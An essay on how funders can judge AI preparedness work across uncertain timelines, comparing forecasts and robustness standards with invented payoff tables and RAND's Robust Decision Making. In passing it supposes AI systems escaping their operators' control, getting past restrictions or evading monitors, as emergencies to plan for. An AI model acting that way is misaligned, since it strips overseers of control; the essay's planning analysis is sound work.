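# Judging AI preparedness work whose value does not depend on any single forecast

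## What AI preparedness work is and why it is hard to judge

AI preparedness work is done in advance so that people and institutions can notice, withstand or respond to harm from artificial intelligence. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders pay for it, and it ranges from writing emergency plans to staffing teams that test new AI systems. Its advocates often say it is worth having however AI develops, because somebody will need to know whom to call whether very capable systems arrive next year or in thirty years. This argument appeals to funders who distrust forecasts, but it is hard to check, as a simple invented case shows.

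Suppose a government pays a team to write a plan for containing a dangerous AI system that has escaped its operators' control. The ministries sign the plan, and five years pass without an emergency. Those years don't show whether the money was well spent, because they are equally consistent with an excellent plan that was never needed and a plan that would have failed in its first hour. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, also found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so two ministries could disagree about whether those five years included an emergency.

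### The main kinds of work

Emergency protocols set out who does what when something goes wrong. For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents.

Incident reporting means developers tell an authority when a system has caused harm or got past its restrictions. Contact channels, such as a hotline, let a worried engineer or a foreign ministry reach somebody who can act. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that tracking incidents lets people learn which risks are real and build their ability to respond.

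Government evaluation teams, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, test AI systems for dangerous abilities so that officials do not have to rely on what developers tell them. Trained staff are people elsewhere in government who would recognise an AI emergency and know how to respond. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed in *AI Emergency Preparedness* staffing a US government hotline with such people and setting up a unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers.

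Rehearsals range from full drills to tabletop exercises, in which officials or staff talk through their response to an invented crisis. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies now rehearse for worst cases too.

Most of these are weak alone. A hotline does little good if the person answering cannot tell a software bug from a system evading its monitors. The Future Society points out that California, New York and the EU have adopted rules on AI incident reporting, but that "reporting is not response" and that no US federal plan covers the moment when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The Future Society is a non-profit that does emergency planning, so it has an interest in the matter. Funders hope all this work will build institutional capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, legal authority, information and procedures that let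 a body act when it has to.

### Why advocates avoid relying on one forecast

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Some projects are forecast-dependent bets, which are valuable in some futures but worth little or nothing in others. For instance, a ten-year programme to train new safety researchers loses most of its value if the decisive systems arrive in two years. Advocates of preparedness work want to avoid depending on a forecast in this way. Wasil and colleagues model their approach on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing.

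The published timelines give them good reason. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, reports the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, which reached 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Two individual views date from November 2026. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) announced the podcaster's change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Two weeks later Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted slower progress on Patel's podcast, in an episode summarised in *AI researchers debate what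 we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

| Who, and when asked | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, April–May 2026 | A commercial AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Experts: median 2050. Superforecasters: median 2047. Both assume that it happens before 2100 |
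| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2116 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Erdil, in the debate that Patel hosted, November 2026 | A runaway acceleration of AI research produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
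| Erdil, same debate | "Full automation", left undefined in the summary | Median 2040 |

Taking a date near the middle of these forecasts would be a mistake because they don't all predict the same thing. The year 2047 appears twice in the table, for example. The superforecasters gave it for AI that does office work and other non-physical work very well. The AI researchers, who answered two and a half years earlier, gave it for machines that do everything, including plumbing and surgery.

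The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The panel's 50% chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% without that assumption. Since the experts put three quarters of their conditional probability before 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, later than the headline date. The panel was also forecasting when most of its members would agree that the milestone had passed, which may be later than when it actually passed. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

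Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which the chance of a milestone would reach a given level, and the other half for the chance by a given year. For the same milestone, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Asking about "all occupations" instead of "all tasks" moved the date by 69 years, although the two questions describe nearly the same event. Forecasts can also use similar names for different milestones. Grace and colleagues call their all-tasks milestone "high-level machine intelligence". The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses almost the same name for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and the forecasters it surveyed gave a median of 2030.

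Different definitions do not fully explain the gap between the two forecasts, though. The panel's bar is lower than Patel's in one respect, because beating a 90th-percentile professional is easier than matching the best expert in the field, yet the panel's date is about twenty years later. The panel also adds limits on cost and availability, and it answered before the advances in mathematics that changed Patel's mind, but it would be surprising if those differences accounted for the whole gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also says that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often come to very different conclusions.

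Individual forecasts also change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought such an AI likely to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A project that based its schedule on the August forecast would have had to revise that schedule within three months.

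Forecasters' track records also give little reassurance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous eighteen months and found that most had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters' by the most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the errors all run in one direction, forecasts can be corrected and still used, which seems right for forecasts of AI's abilities. But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, so assuming that everything would happen sooner than forecast would have made those predictions worse.

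If the government in the opening case commissioned its plan today, the five years would run to late 2031. On Patel's view, systems better than any human expert would arrive within that time, but the panel's median puts their arrival almost two decades after it ends. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it presumes more time than we may have, and equally bad if it presumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

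People who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive can often agree that the world is unprepared for it. In his debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo put the chance of runaway acceleration before 2029 above 50%, against Erdil's 20%, but both held that society needs a workable plan either way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) describes foreign-policy experts who disagreed about almost everything except that nobody is ready to govern the AI that is coming. This agreement is some evidence that preparedness work is needed, but no evidence that any particular project meets that need.

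### What makes the work hard to judge

Judging a particular project requires estimating its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it. In an invented example, a town's fire brigade attends 100 fires in a year, and fire damage comes to £2 million. Without the brigade, neighbours with hoses and engines from the next town would have held the damage to £5 million. The brigade's counterfactual impact is therefore £3 million of avoided damage. The number of call-outs doesn't measure this impact, and crediting the brigade with every building still standing would greatly overstate it.

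A proxy measure is something you can observe now and use in place of the outcome you care about. The town might use the average time between a call and an engine's arrival. This is easy to collect, and shorter times usually go with less damage, but a brigade could also shorten them by setting off with half-empty tanks. With 100 fires a year, the town would soon notice the problem by comparing arrival times with damage.

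Funders of AI preparedness work mostly cannot make that comparison, because the emergency they have in mind is rare or has never happened. A containment plan is used only after an emergency has begun, so it does not affect how often emergencies begin. Five years without an emergency are therefore as likely with a bad plan as with a good one, and should not change a funder's opinion of the plan. Such years do provide a little evidence about work meant to prevent emergencies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this work would cut the yearly chance of an emergency from 10% to 5% if it is effective. The chance of five years without an emergency is 0.9⁵, or 59%, if the work is useless and 0.95⁵, or 77%, if it is effective. A funder who initially gave the work a 50% chance of being effective should raise that to about 57%. Smaller incidents happen more often and provide some evidence, but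 it is an open question how far skill at handling them carries over to a large emergency.

Success would be hard to see even if trouble were common. Suppose an engineer calls a hotline about a model that is acting outside its task, and the company shuts the model down the same morning. The only record is a line in a log, whereas a failure would have been in the newspapers. The call may have averted a disaster, but more likely little would have happened anyway, and no one will ever know which. The number of reports a channel receives, the obvious proxy for its success, is also hard to interpret, since a rise can mean that more is going wrong or that more people trust the channel.

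Finally, people can defend good and useless work in the same words. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the standard argument that response mechanisms should exist before a crisis, so that nobody has to invent them during one. That is true, but people can say it as sincerely about a neglected plan with out-of-date phone numbers as about a plan that works. Calling a plan "useful on any timeline" has the same weakness, because the value of a useless plan doesn't depend on the timeline either.

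Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which summarises Curi's report. Practising for a political backlash is reasonable for a company, but it is quite different from practising how to stop the attack. Someone seeking money for either exercise could still truthfully call it preparation for an AI emergency that will be useful whenever the emergency comes.

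## What it means for a project to be robust across many futures

A project is robust if it performs acceptably across many plausible futures, which is what people claim when they call it useful on any timeline. "Acceptably" could mean that the project beats every alternative in every future, that it is good enough in most futures, that its worst result is better than any alternative's, that nobody will much regret choosing it, or that it does best on average when the funder weights each future by its probability. A project can meet one of these standards and fail others, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the standard.

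### Three projects and four futures

An invented example shows how much the results of applying the standards can differ. A funder can make one grant and has three applications. One team wants to write an emergency protocol. Another proposes a sprint project, an all-out effort to make the AI systems now in development safer. The third wants to slowly build a new public institution with its own staff and legal powers. The table gives each project's value in arbitrary points, depending on when or how AI transforms society. The numbers are made up, and the table omits the years 2040 to 2045 to stay small.

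| Project | Before 2030 | In the 2030s | After 2045 | By an unforeseen route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency protocol | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Sprint project | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow-built institution | 0 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The sprint is very valuable if the decisive systems are the ones companies are building today, and has little value otherwise. The institution would have no value if today's systems are decisive, because it would not be finished before 2030. The protocol is modestly useful in all the futures considered.

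Dominance is the most demanding standard. One project dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. A project that dominated all its rivals would deserve the grant whatever anyone believed about timelines, but none of these projects dominates all the others. The protocol, which most people would probably call the robust choice, is not the best project in any of the four futures.

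Satisficing means looking for an option that is good enough. If the funder wants at least 4 points in most futures, only the institution qualifies, because it reaches that score in three of the four. But the result depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 3, the protocol passes in all four futures and the institution still passes in three. With a pass mark of 8, only the sprint ever passes. A funder who sets the mark after seeing the scores can therefore make any of the three projects look robust.

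Under maximin, the funder chooses the project whose worst result is best. This favours the protocol, which is never worth less than 3 points, while the other two projects can be worth nothing. Because the rule ignores everything except the worst case, it would still favour the protocol if the institution were worth 700 points in the 2030s instead of 7. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models that economists use to study climate policy, says that maximin often leads to overly conservative decisions.

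Regret is the gap, in a given future, between what a choice achieves and what the best available choice would have achieved. Before 2030, for example, the protocol's regret is 8, because it achieves 4 and the sprint would have achieved 12. The largest regret is 8 for the protocol, 12 for the institution and 6 for the sprint. A funder who follows the minimax regret rule, which minimizes the largest regret, would choose the sprint, even though it is worth nothing in half of the futures. Minimax regret is a standard technical meaning of "robust", though few people have it in mind when they use the word.

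The remaining standard is expected value: multiply each payoff by the probability of its future and add up the results. A funder can use a broad distribution, which spreads probability over all four futures, and in that sense rely on no single forecast. The calculation still needs probabilities, though, and the answer can turn on them. Let *p* be the probability of transformation before 2030, and suppose that the other three futures are equally likely. The expected values are:

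- protocol: 4*p* + 11(1 − *p*)/3
- sprint: 12*p* + 2(1 − *p*)/3
- institution: 17(1 − *p*)/3

The sprint and the institution have equal expected value when *p* is 5/17, or about 29%. Below that the institution has the highest expected value, and above it the sprint does. The protocol can have the highest only if the three later columns are not equally likely. For example, with a 25% chance of transformation before 2030 and a 75% chance of an unforeseen route, the protocol scores 3.25 and the other two score 3. Expecting an unforeseen route is therefore a reason to prefer the protocol, but believing that transformation could happen at any time is not enough.

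The break-even figure makes forecasting much easier because the funder only has to judge whether *p* is above or below 29%, without working out a full timeline. In the debate described in the previous section, Erdil put runaway acceleration before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If those figures also applied to the slightly different event in the table, Erdil should fund the institution and Kokotajlo should fund the sprint. Neither should give the grant to the protocol, even though they could agree that it is worth having.

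The break-even probability is only as accurate as the payoffs used to calculate it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planning for more difficult scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. If that is true of the sprint, its two payoffs of zero are too low. Raising both to 2 lowers the break-even probability from 29% to 23%.

### Robust portfolios made from fragile projects

Funders rarely have to put everything into one project. Suppose that this one can split the grant, that a quarter of the money buys a quarter of a project's value in every future, and that the projects neither help nor hinder each other. Some of the possible splits are better than anything in the first table:

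| Split | Before 2030 | In the 2030s | After 2045 | By an unforeseen route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% sprint, 75% institution | 3 | 5.75 | 4.5 | 3 |
| One third sprint, two thirds institution | 4 | 5.33 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 80% protocol, 20% institution | 3.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The 25/75 split has the same worst result as the protocol, 3 points, and a higher simple average, 4.06 against 3.75. But neither project in the split is robust on its own, because each is worth nothing in at least one future.

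If a third of the money goes to the sprint and the three later columns are equally likely, the expected value of the split is exactly 4 points, whatever the chance of transformation before 2030. People who expect short timelines and people who expect long ones would therefore value the split equally, even though the value of each project in it depends on the forecast. The protocol's expected value is lower unless transformation before 2030 is certain.

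The protocol is still useful. Mixing it with a little of the institution gives a worst-case result of 3.2, the highest that any split of the three projects can achieve. Robustness can belong to a portfolio, so when judging a single application, it is often better to ask what the project adds to everything else the funder supports than whether it is robust by itself.

Even a good mix of policies can be the wrong choice in some futures, as a well-known example from climate policy shows. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) uses the method described below to find a robust mix of carbon taxes and subsidies for new technology. In an early study of the same problem, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared taxes alone, subsidies alone and a combination over 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination could do better than taxes alone only if energy users differed in their preferences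 and either the new technology got cheaper with scale or people learned about it by adopting it.

The results in this example depend heavily on the assumption that projects are divisible and have linear returns, which is often false. An institution usually needs a minimum number of staff before it can do anything. If the institution in the example were useless on less than 80% of its budget, the 25/75 split would deliver 3 points before 2030, half a point in the 2030s and nothing in the other two futures. If returns diminish, so that the first part of each budget does most of the good, splitting is better than it looks in the table. Projects can also depend on each other, as when a hotline needs trained people to answer it.

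A funder who maximises expected value, with linear returns and settled probabilities, has no reason to split funding between projects, because no mix can have a higher expected value than the best project in it. The case for a mixed portfolio therefore rests on diminishing returns, a special concern to avoid the worst outcomes, or doubt about the probabilities.

### How Robust Decision Making works

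Real decisions involve many more uncertain factors than four columns can hold, and the factors interact. Researchers at RAND developed a procedure called Robust Decision Making for such cases around 2000. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it would fail, instead of predicting the future and then choosing a plan to suit it.

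Their main example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California. In 2005 it adopted a long-range plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. The plan did not account for climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped the agency test it.

The work begins with framing, when the people responsible for the decision set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. The agency defined failure as any case in which the plan's total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

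Next, the analysts run the plan through a computer model many times under different assumptions. Here they ran 200 cases to 2030, varying the climate, the agency's success in carrying out its plan, and social and economic conditions. The 2005 plan failed in about 120 of them, or 60%. This is the share of cases tested, not the probability of failure, because the method does not require anyone to estimate how likely each case is.

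The third step is to find out what the failures have in common. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and the plan generally failed only when all three went wrong together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain that soaks into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. This is far more useful to a manager than a count of failures, because it describes a specific danger that the agency can watch for.

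Then the analysts compare alternatives and their trade-offs. One alternative kept all the plan's early actions but added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between projected supply and demand had grown too large. This cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. Making every improvement on the list at the start would have removed almost all the failures, but would have been the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose the plan with regular checks, plus some extra early work on recycling and on storing surplus water for dry years. That combination failed in 25 cases.

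The last step is to revise the options and repeat the process until the decision-makers are satisfied with a plan. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that much of the method's value comes from this step. Decision theory normally starts from a finished table of options and futures, like the one above, and explains little about where the options come from. Robust Decision Making uses the failures of one plan to invent a better one. In the water case, nearly all the improvement came from an option that was not in the original plan.

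That improvement depends on the agency making the checks and acting on them, which the model assumes. A check every five years may also suit rainfall better than AI, because some of the AI forecasts in the previous section changed within three months.

Lempert and colleagues also describe a case where the method reversed a conclusion that rested on a single prediction. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of model runs. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The two agencies would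 have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any level of compensation above zero.

Both examples come from the organisation that developed the method, and both report what happened in a model. The step that finds the failures is also less precise than its results make it look. Helgeson describes an application to Californian water management that had 16 uncertain inputs. The software summarised the leading strategy's failures as two simple regions defined by only three of those inputs. In each region nearly 40% of the runs were successes, and a quarter of all the failures lay outside both. The researchers accepted this because people can understand and discuss two simple regions, which is hard to do with points scattered across 16 dimensions. That tradeoff seems reasonable, but a funder who hears that a plan "fails only if X and Y happen together" should ask how many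 failures that description leaves out.

Helgeson also notes a bias in the analysis, which divides futures according to what matters for one favoured plan, usually the existing one. That division may be a poor fit for other plans. The usual remedy is to repeat the analysis with a different plan as the favoured one.

### How often the standards disagree

It is easy to invent a table in which every standard gives a different answer. To see how often standards disagree in more realistic cases, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, compared ten measures of robustness on three water problems: 72 ways of expanding the supply in southern Adelaide, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood-protection plans for a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta. For every pair of measures, they counted how often both ranked two options in the same order.

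Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 98% of comparisons for flooding at Lake Como, but on only 46% in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide options had a reliability of 0% in their worst scenario, so maximin ranked them as equal while minimax regret could still separate them. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come more from these ties than from the two measures ranking options in opposite orders. Minimax regret and the simple average over all scenarios agreed on at least 89% of comparisons in every case.

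Measures of how well the options do thus agreed more often than the invented table would suggest, but measures of other things did not. In Adelaide, maximin agreed on just 8% of comparisons with a measure based only on how sharply an option's results cluster.

McPhail and colleagues give two reasons for the pattern. Two measures tend to agree if they process the results in similar ways, and they also tend to agree if one option does better than the other in most scenarios. An option that does better in every scenario stays ahead whichever measure the analyst uses. AI preparedness looks like a hard case because which of two projects does better can depend on whether timelines are short or long, as with the sprint and the institution. A funder comparing two versions of the same emergency protocol can probably worry less about which measure to use.

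They also suggest matching the measure to the problem. A pass mark suits problems with a real limit, such as keeping a city from running out of water. Regret suits a decision-maker worried about paying for capacity that proves unnecessary. Extreme scenarios deserve more weight when the consequences of failure are worse. This is a strong reason to weight them heavily in preparedness work, though it does not justify ignoring every future except the worst.

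Other studies reach similar conclusions. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five robustness measures on a European energy policy. They advised analysts to use several measures, and in particular to report average performance separately from how widely the results vary. Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Is robustness really robust?*, found that performance at Lake Como differed considerably depending on the definition of robustness, and recommended treating that definition as another uncertain factor in the analysis. Sangiorgio and Castelletti (2025), in *Solving the robustness puzzle*, added that the choice of scenarios and the way analysts search for solutions also matter, and that both interact with the choice of measure.

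### Whether "good enough in most futures" is a sound rule

Researchers who use Robust Decision Making tend to recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that does well enough across the widest range of futures. Advocates of preparedness work usually seem to mean something close to this when they call a project robust. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) doubt that experience can show whether the rule is a good one, because the methods are too new and the policies too long-term to have a useful track record. The rule therefore has to be justified by argument.

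The argument in its favour is that a choice that looks best on the funder's own guess at the probabilities may be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Suppose the evidence allows a probability of transformation before 2030 anywhere from 10% to 50%, with the other three futures again equally likely. As that probability rises, the institution's expected value falls from 5.1 to 2.8 and the sprint's rises from 1.8 to 6.3, while the protocol's stays between 3.7 and 3.8. If the funder needs at least 3.5, the protocol is the only single project that qualifies across the whole range. This is the strongest case for the protocol that the table allows, but putting a third of the money into the sprint and the rest into the institution would still beat it, with an expected value of about 4 across the range.

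Mogensen and Thorstad mainly worry that the rule brings back the probabilities it was supposed to avoid. To say that a project succeeds in "most" futures, we have to count them, which gives each one equal weight. In the original table, the institution scores at least 4 points in three futures out of four. If we split "before 2030" into three futures, for 2027, 2028 and 2029, with the same payoffs, the protocol scores at least 4 in four futures out of six, and the institution in only three. The robust choice switches from the institution to the protocol, even though we have learned nothing new about AI.

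Defenders could respond by counting probability distributions instead of futures. They might argue that no distribution in the range is the correct one, so weighting the distributions is not the same as assigning probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, and point out that writers in the field often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one. If so, weighting the distributions commits the funder to a single forecast. Someone who thinks that *p* is equally likely to be 10% or 50% should act as if it were 30%, which is just enough to favour the sprint in the table.

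Another difficulty is that regret, which users of Robust Decision Making often use to decide what counts as good enough, depends on which other options are available. Suppose the funder receives a fourth application, for a research programme worth 12 points after 2045 and nothing in any other future. The sprint's largest regret rises from 6 to 12 and the protocol's from 8 to 9, so minimax regret now favours the protocol. The new programme changes which project gets the grant, even though it is not funded itself. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which a candidate with no chance of winning decides which of the others wins.

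They prefer a fixed pass mark because new applications cannot shift it. They also think it suits catastrophic risks better, because a catastrophe is bad in itself, not just worse than an achievable alternative. The main argument against it is that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish later compared with the alternatives they had. This is understandable, but it seems a poor basis for choosing between emergency plans.

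Even with a fixed mark, a "good enough" rule can rate a worse option as equal to a better one. Imagine a weaker version of the institution that scores 0, 5, 4 and 4. It passes a mark of 4 in the same three futures as the original, so the two are equal under the rule, although the original is better in two futures and worse in none. Mogensen and Thorstad propose using the rule as a first filter and then discarding any option that another dominates in this way.

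The philosopher John Broome, whose view Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, would keep using expected value. Writing about climate change, Broome accepts that the evidence does not determine the probabilities, but still advises people to "do your best with probabilities and values." The objection about hidden weights strengthens this reply, because if every way of counting futures gives them weights, it is better to state the weights so that others can challenge them.

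The weakness of the reply is that a best guess may have little evidence behind it. Near the break-even point, changing *p* from 28% to 31% moves the whole grant to a different project, but choosing the wrong one there loses little expected value because the two are almost equal. Large errors, such as guessing 10% when the evidence pointed to 50%, are the more serious danger. On balance, the expected-value side has the stronger argument in principle, but a funder should still publish the range of probabilities over which the chosen project has the higher expected value. Robust Decision Making would provide much the same information.

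### Attempts to model AI policy this way

People have been recommending these methods for AI for some time. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a LessWrong post, proposed applying them to AI governance, and *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes the general case for using them in periods of rapid change. But no study of AI policy seems to have run a real plan through a model of many futures to see where it fails, as RAND did for the water agency.

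One obstacle is the number of possible combinations of factors. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, reviewed several attempts to plan for AI with scenarios, including one in which Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield asked how well EU competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their factors allowed 486 combinations, too many to consider by hand, so they mostly took the factors one at a time. That misses interactions like those in the water case, where none of the three dangerous conditions would have looked serious alone.

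Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and 15,116,544 possible combinations. They used a computer to reduce these to four scenarios, grouping the combinations with the help of a survey of expert forecasts. As Convergence Analysis points out, the four scenarios are therefore only as good a guide to the future as those forecasts. Scenario planning was meant to avoid this dependence on forecasts.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, come closest to applying several standards of robustness to AI preparedness. They collected 28 crisis scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid picking only the most likely or most familiar stories, they varied the scenarios along dimensions fixed in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm. For each scenario, they rated government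 capabilities on whether they would help, whether anything could replace them, and whether using them would do damage elsewhere. They could then work out priorities under five different rules from the same ratings.

Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top almost every time. If this held in a full study, a government could begin work before it had settled its attitude to risk.

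Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat their ranking as tentative. They rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, and none more than twice. The agreement between their rules is also weaker evidence than it appears. All five rules are forms of satisficing, because they count the share of scenarios in which a capability passes some test, and four of them set the same minimum for effectiveness. Given McPhail and colleagues' results, we should expect such similar rules to agree. Only the fifth rule gave different results, and it set a higher minimum, counting a capability only where it would decisively change the outcome. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, and containing an AI system's deployment met it in 32%.

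One of the rules is called "no-regret", which could mislead a funder. It counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing too much damage, but does not compare the capability with what the same money could have achieved elsewhere. A "no-regret" capability can therefore still have a large regret in the sense used above.

The study gives every scenario equal weight, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios then acts as a hidden set of weights. They cite the 15 national scenarios that the United States used for emergency planning in the 2000s. Twelve of them involved terrorism, and the list of capabilities that officials drew up from them was skewed towards terrorism at the expense of other threats.

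## Assumptions about the future that remain in robust projects

A project can do well in every scenario an analyst tries and still depend on an assumption they all share. In the table of three projects, the emergency protocol was worth 4 points before 2030, but only if somebody finished writing it before then. People who call a project useful on any timeline usually mean that its value does not depend on when AI arrives. It may still need a few years of work, steady funding, the right kind of emergency and an official who is allowed to act.

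### How RAND sorts AI policies

In their RAND study of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much each depends on a timeline. They consider some investments worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods quite unlike today's. For governments, these are deep technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in AI capabilities, and forums for international coordination. For AI companies, they list safety research and evaluation capacity, and for research funders, better forecasting methods and better measurement of AI capabilities.

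Other strategies depend on a particular forecast being right. Imposing aggressive safety requirements soon assumes short timelines, while waiting to see how AI affects employment before changing labour policy assumes longer ones.

Sarma and colleagues think the first group will last because it consists of institutional capacity and does not depend on a particular technical design. That is plausible, since people who know how to test one kind of AI system can learn to test another. But their sorting is a judgement drawn from a review of the field, not from a comparison of projects that have been tried. Language models drafted the review under the researchers' direction.

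The two groups also overlap, because a wait-and-see policy includes preparation that has to start early. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government can wait for job losses before helping workers only if it has already built the means to help them. Retraining programmes, portable benefits and room in the budget for higher unemployment insurance take years of legislation and administration.

The robust group has a similar problem, because its investments are robust only across futures that leave enough time to make them. Some leaders of AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues admit that in that case many of the preparations they describe "may not mature in time". They also expect that most of their own research agenda would not matter under the shortest timelines. They sensibly advise beginning immediately and putting quick actions first.

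### The argument from unequal costs

Many advocates of preparedness try to avoid the question of timing by arguing from costs. Sarma and colleagues describe a common version, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Preparing too little for AI would cost more than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and governments may regulate in a panic.
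2. Early investment keeps its value. If transformative AI does not arrive until 2050, the country still has the experts, evaluation teams and monitoring that it paid for in the 2020s.
3. Governments should therefore prepare now.

The first premise compares all the harm a disaster would do with the cost of preparing for it, as if preparation would prevent the whole disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emergency would do 100 units of harm, that preparing costs 5 units, and that there is a 20% chance AI arrives before a later effort could be ready. If preparation would then prevent a tenth of the harm, it saves 2 units on average, which is less than it costs, even though the total harm is twenty times the cost of preparing.

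The second premise can make the argument work. Suppose a funder who waits will have to spend the same 5 units later if AI arrives late, and that a share *k* of any early spending would still be useful then. Given the 80% chance of a late arrival, preparing now saves an average of 4*k* in later spending. Adding the average of 2 units saved by preventing a tenth of the harm gives 2 + 4*k*, which exceeds the cost of 5 only if *k* is above 75%. If preparation would prevent half the harm instead, it saves 10 units on average and is worth buying even if none of it lasts. So the argument holds only if preparation works well or keeps most of its value, and "better safe than sorry" doesn't show that either is true.

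Whether early investment keeps its value depends on what the money buys. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. A set of tests that a government bought in 2026 might be worth little by 2030. If the government hired people who can keep writing new tests, it would probably still benefit from their skills.

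In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less keen on approaches tailored to today's world. He points out that neither large language models nor the transformer design behind them existed nine years earlier, and that in another nine years the leading companies, the governments in power and public opinion about AI may all be different.

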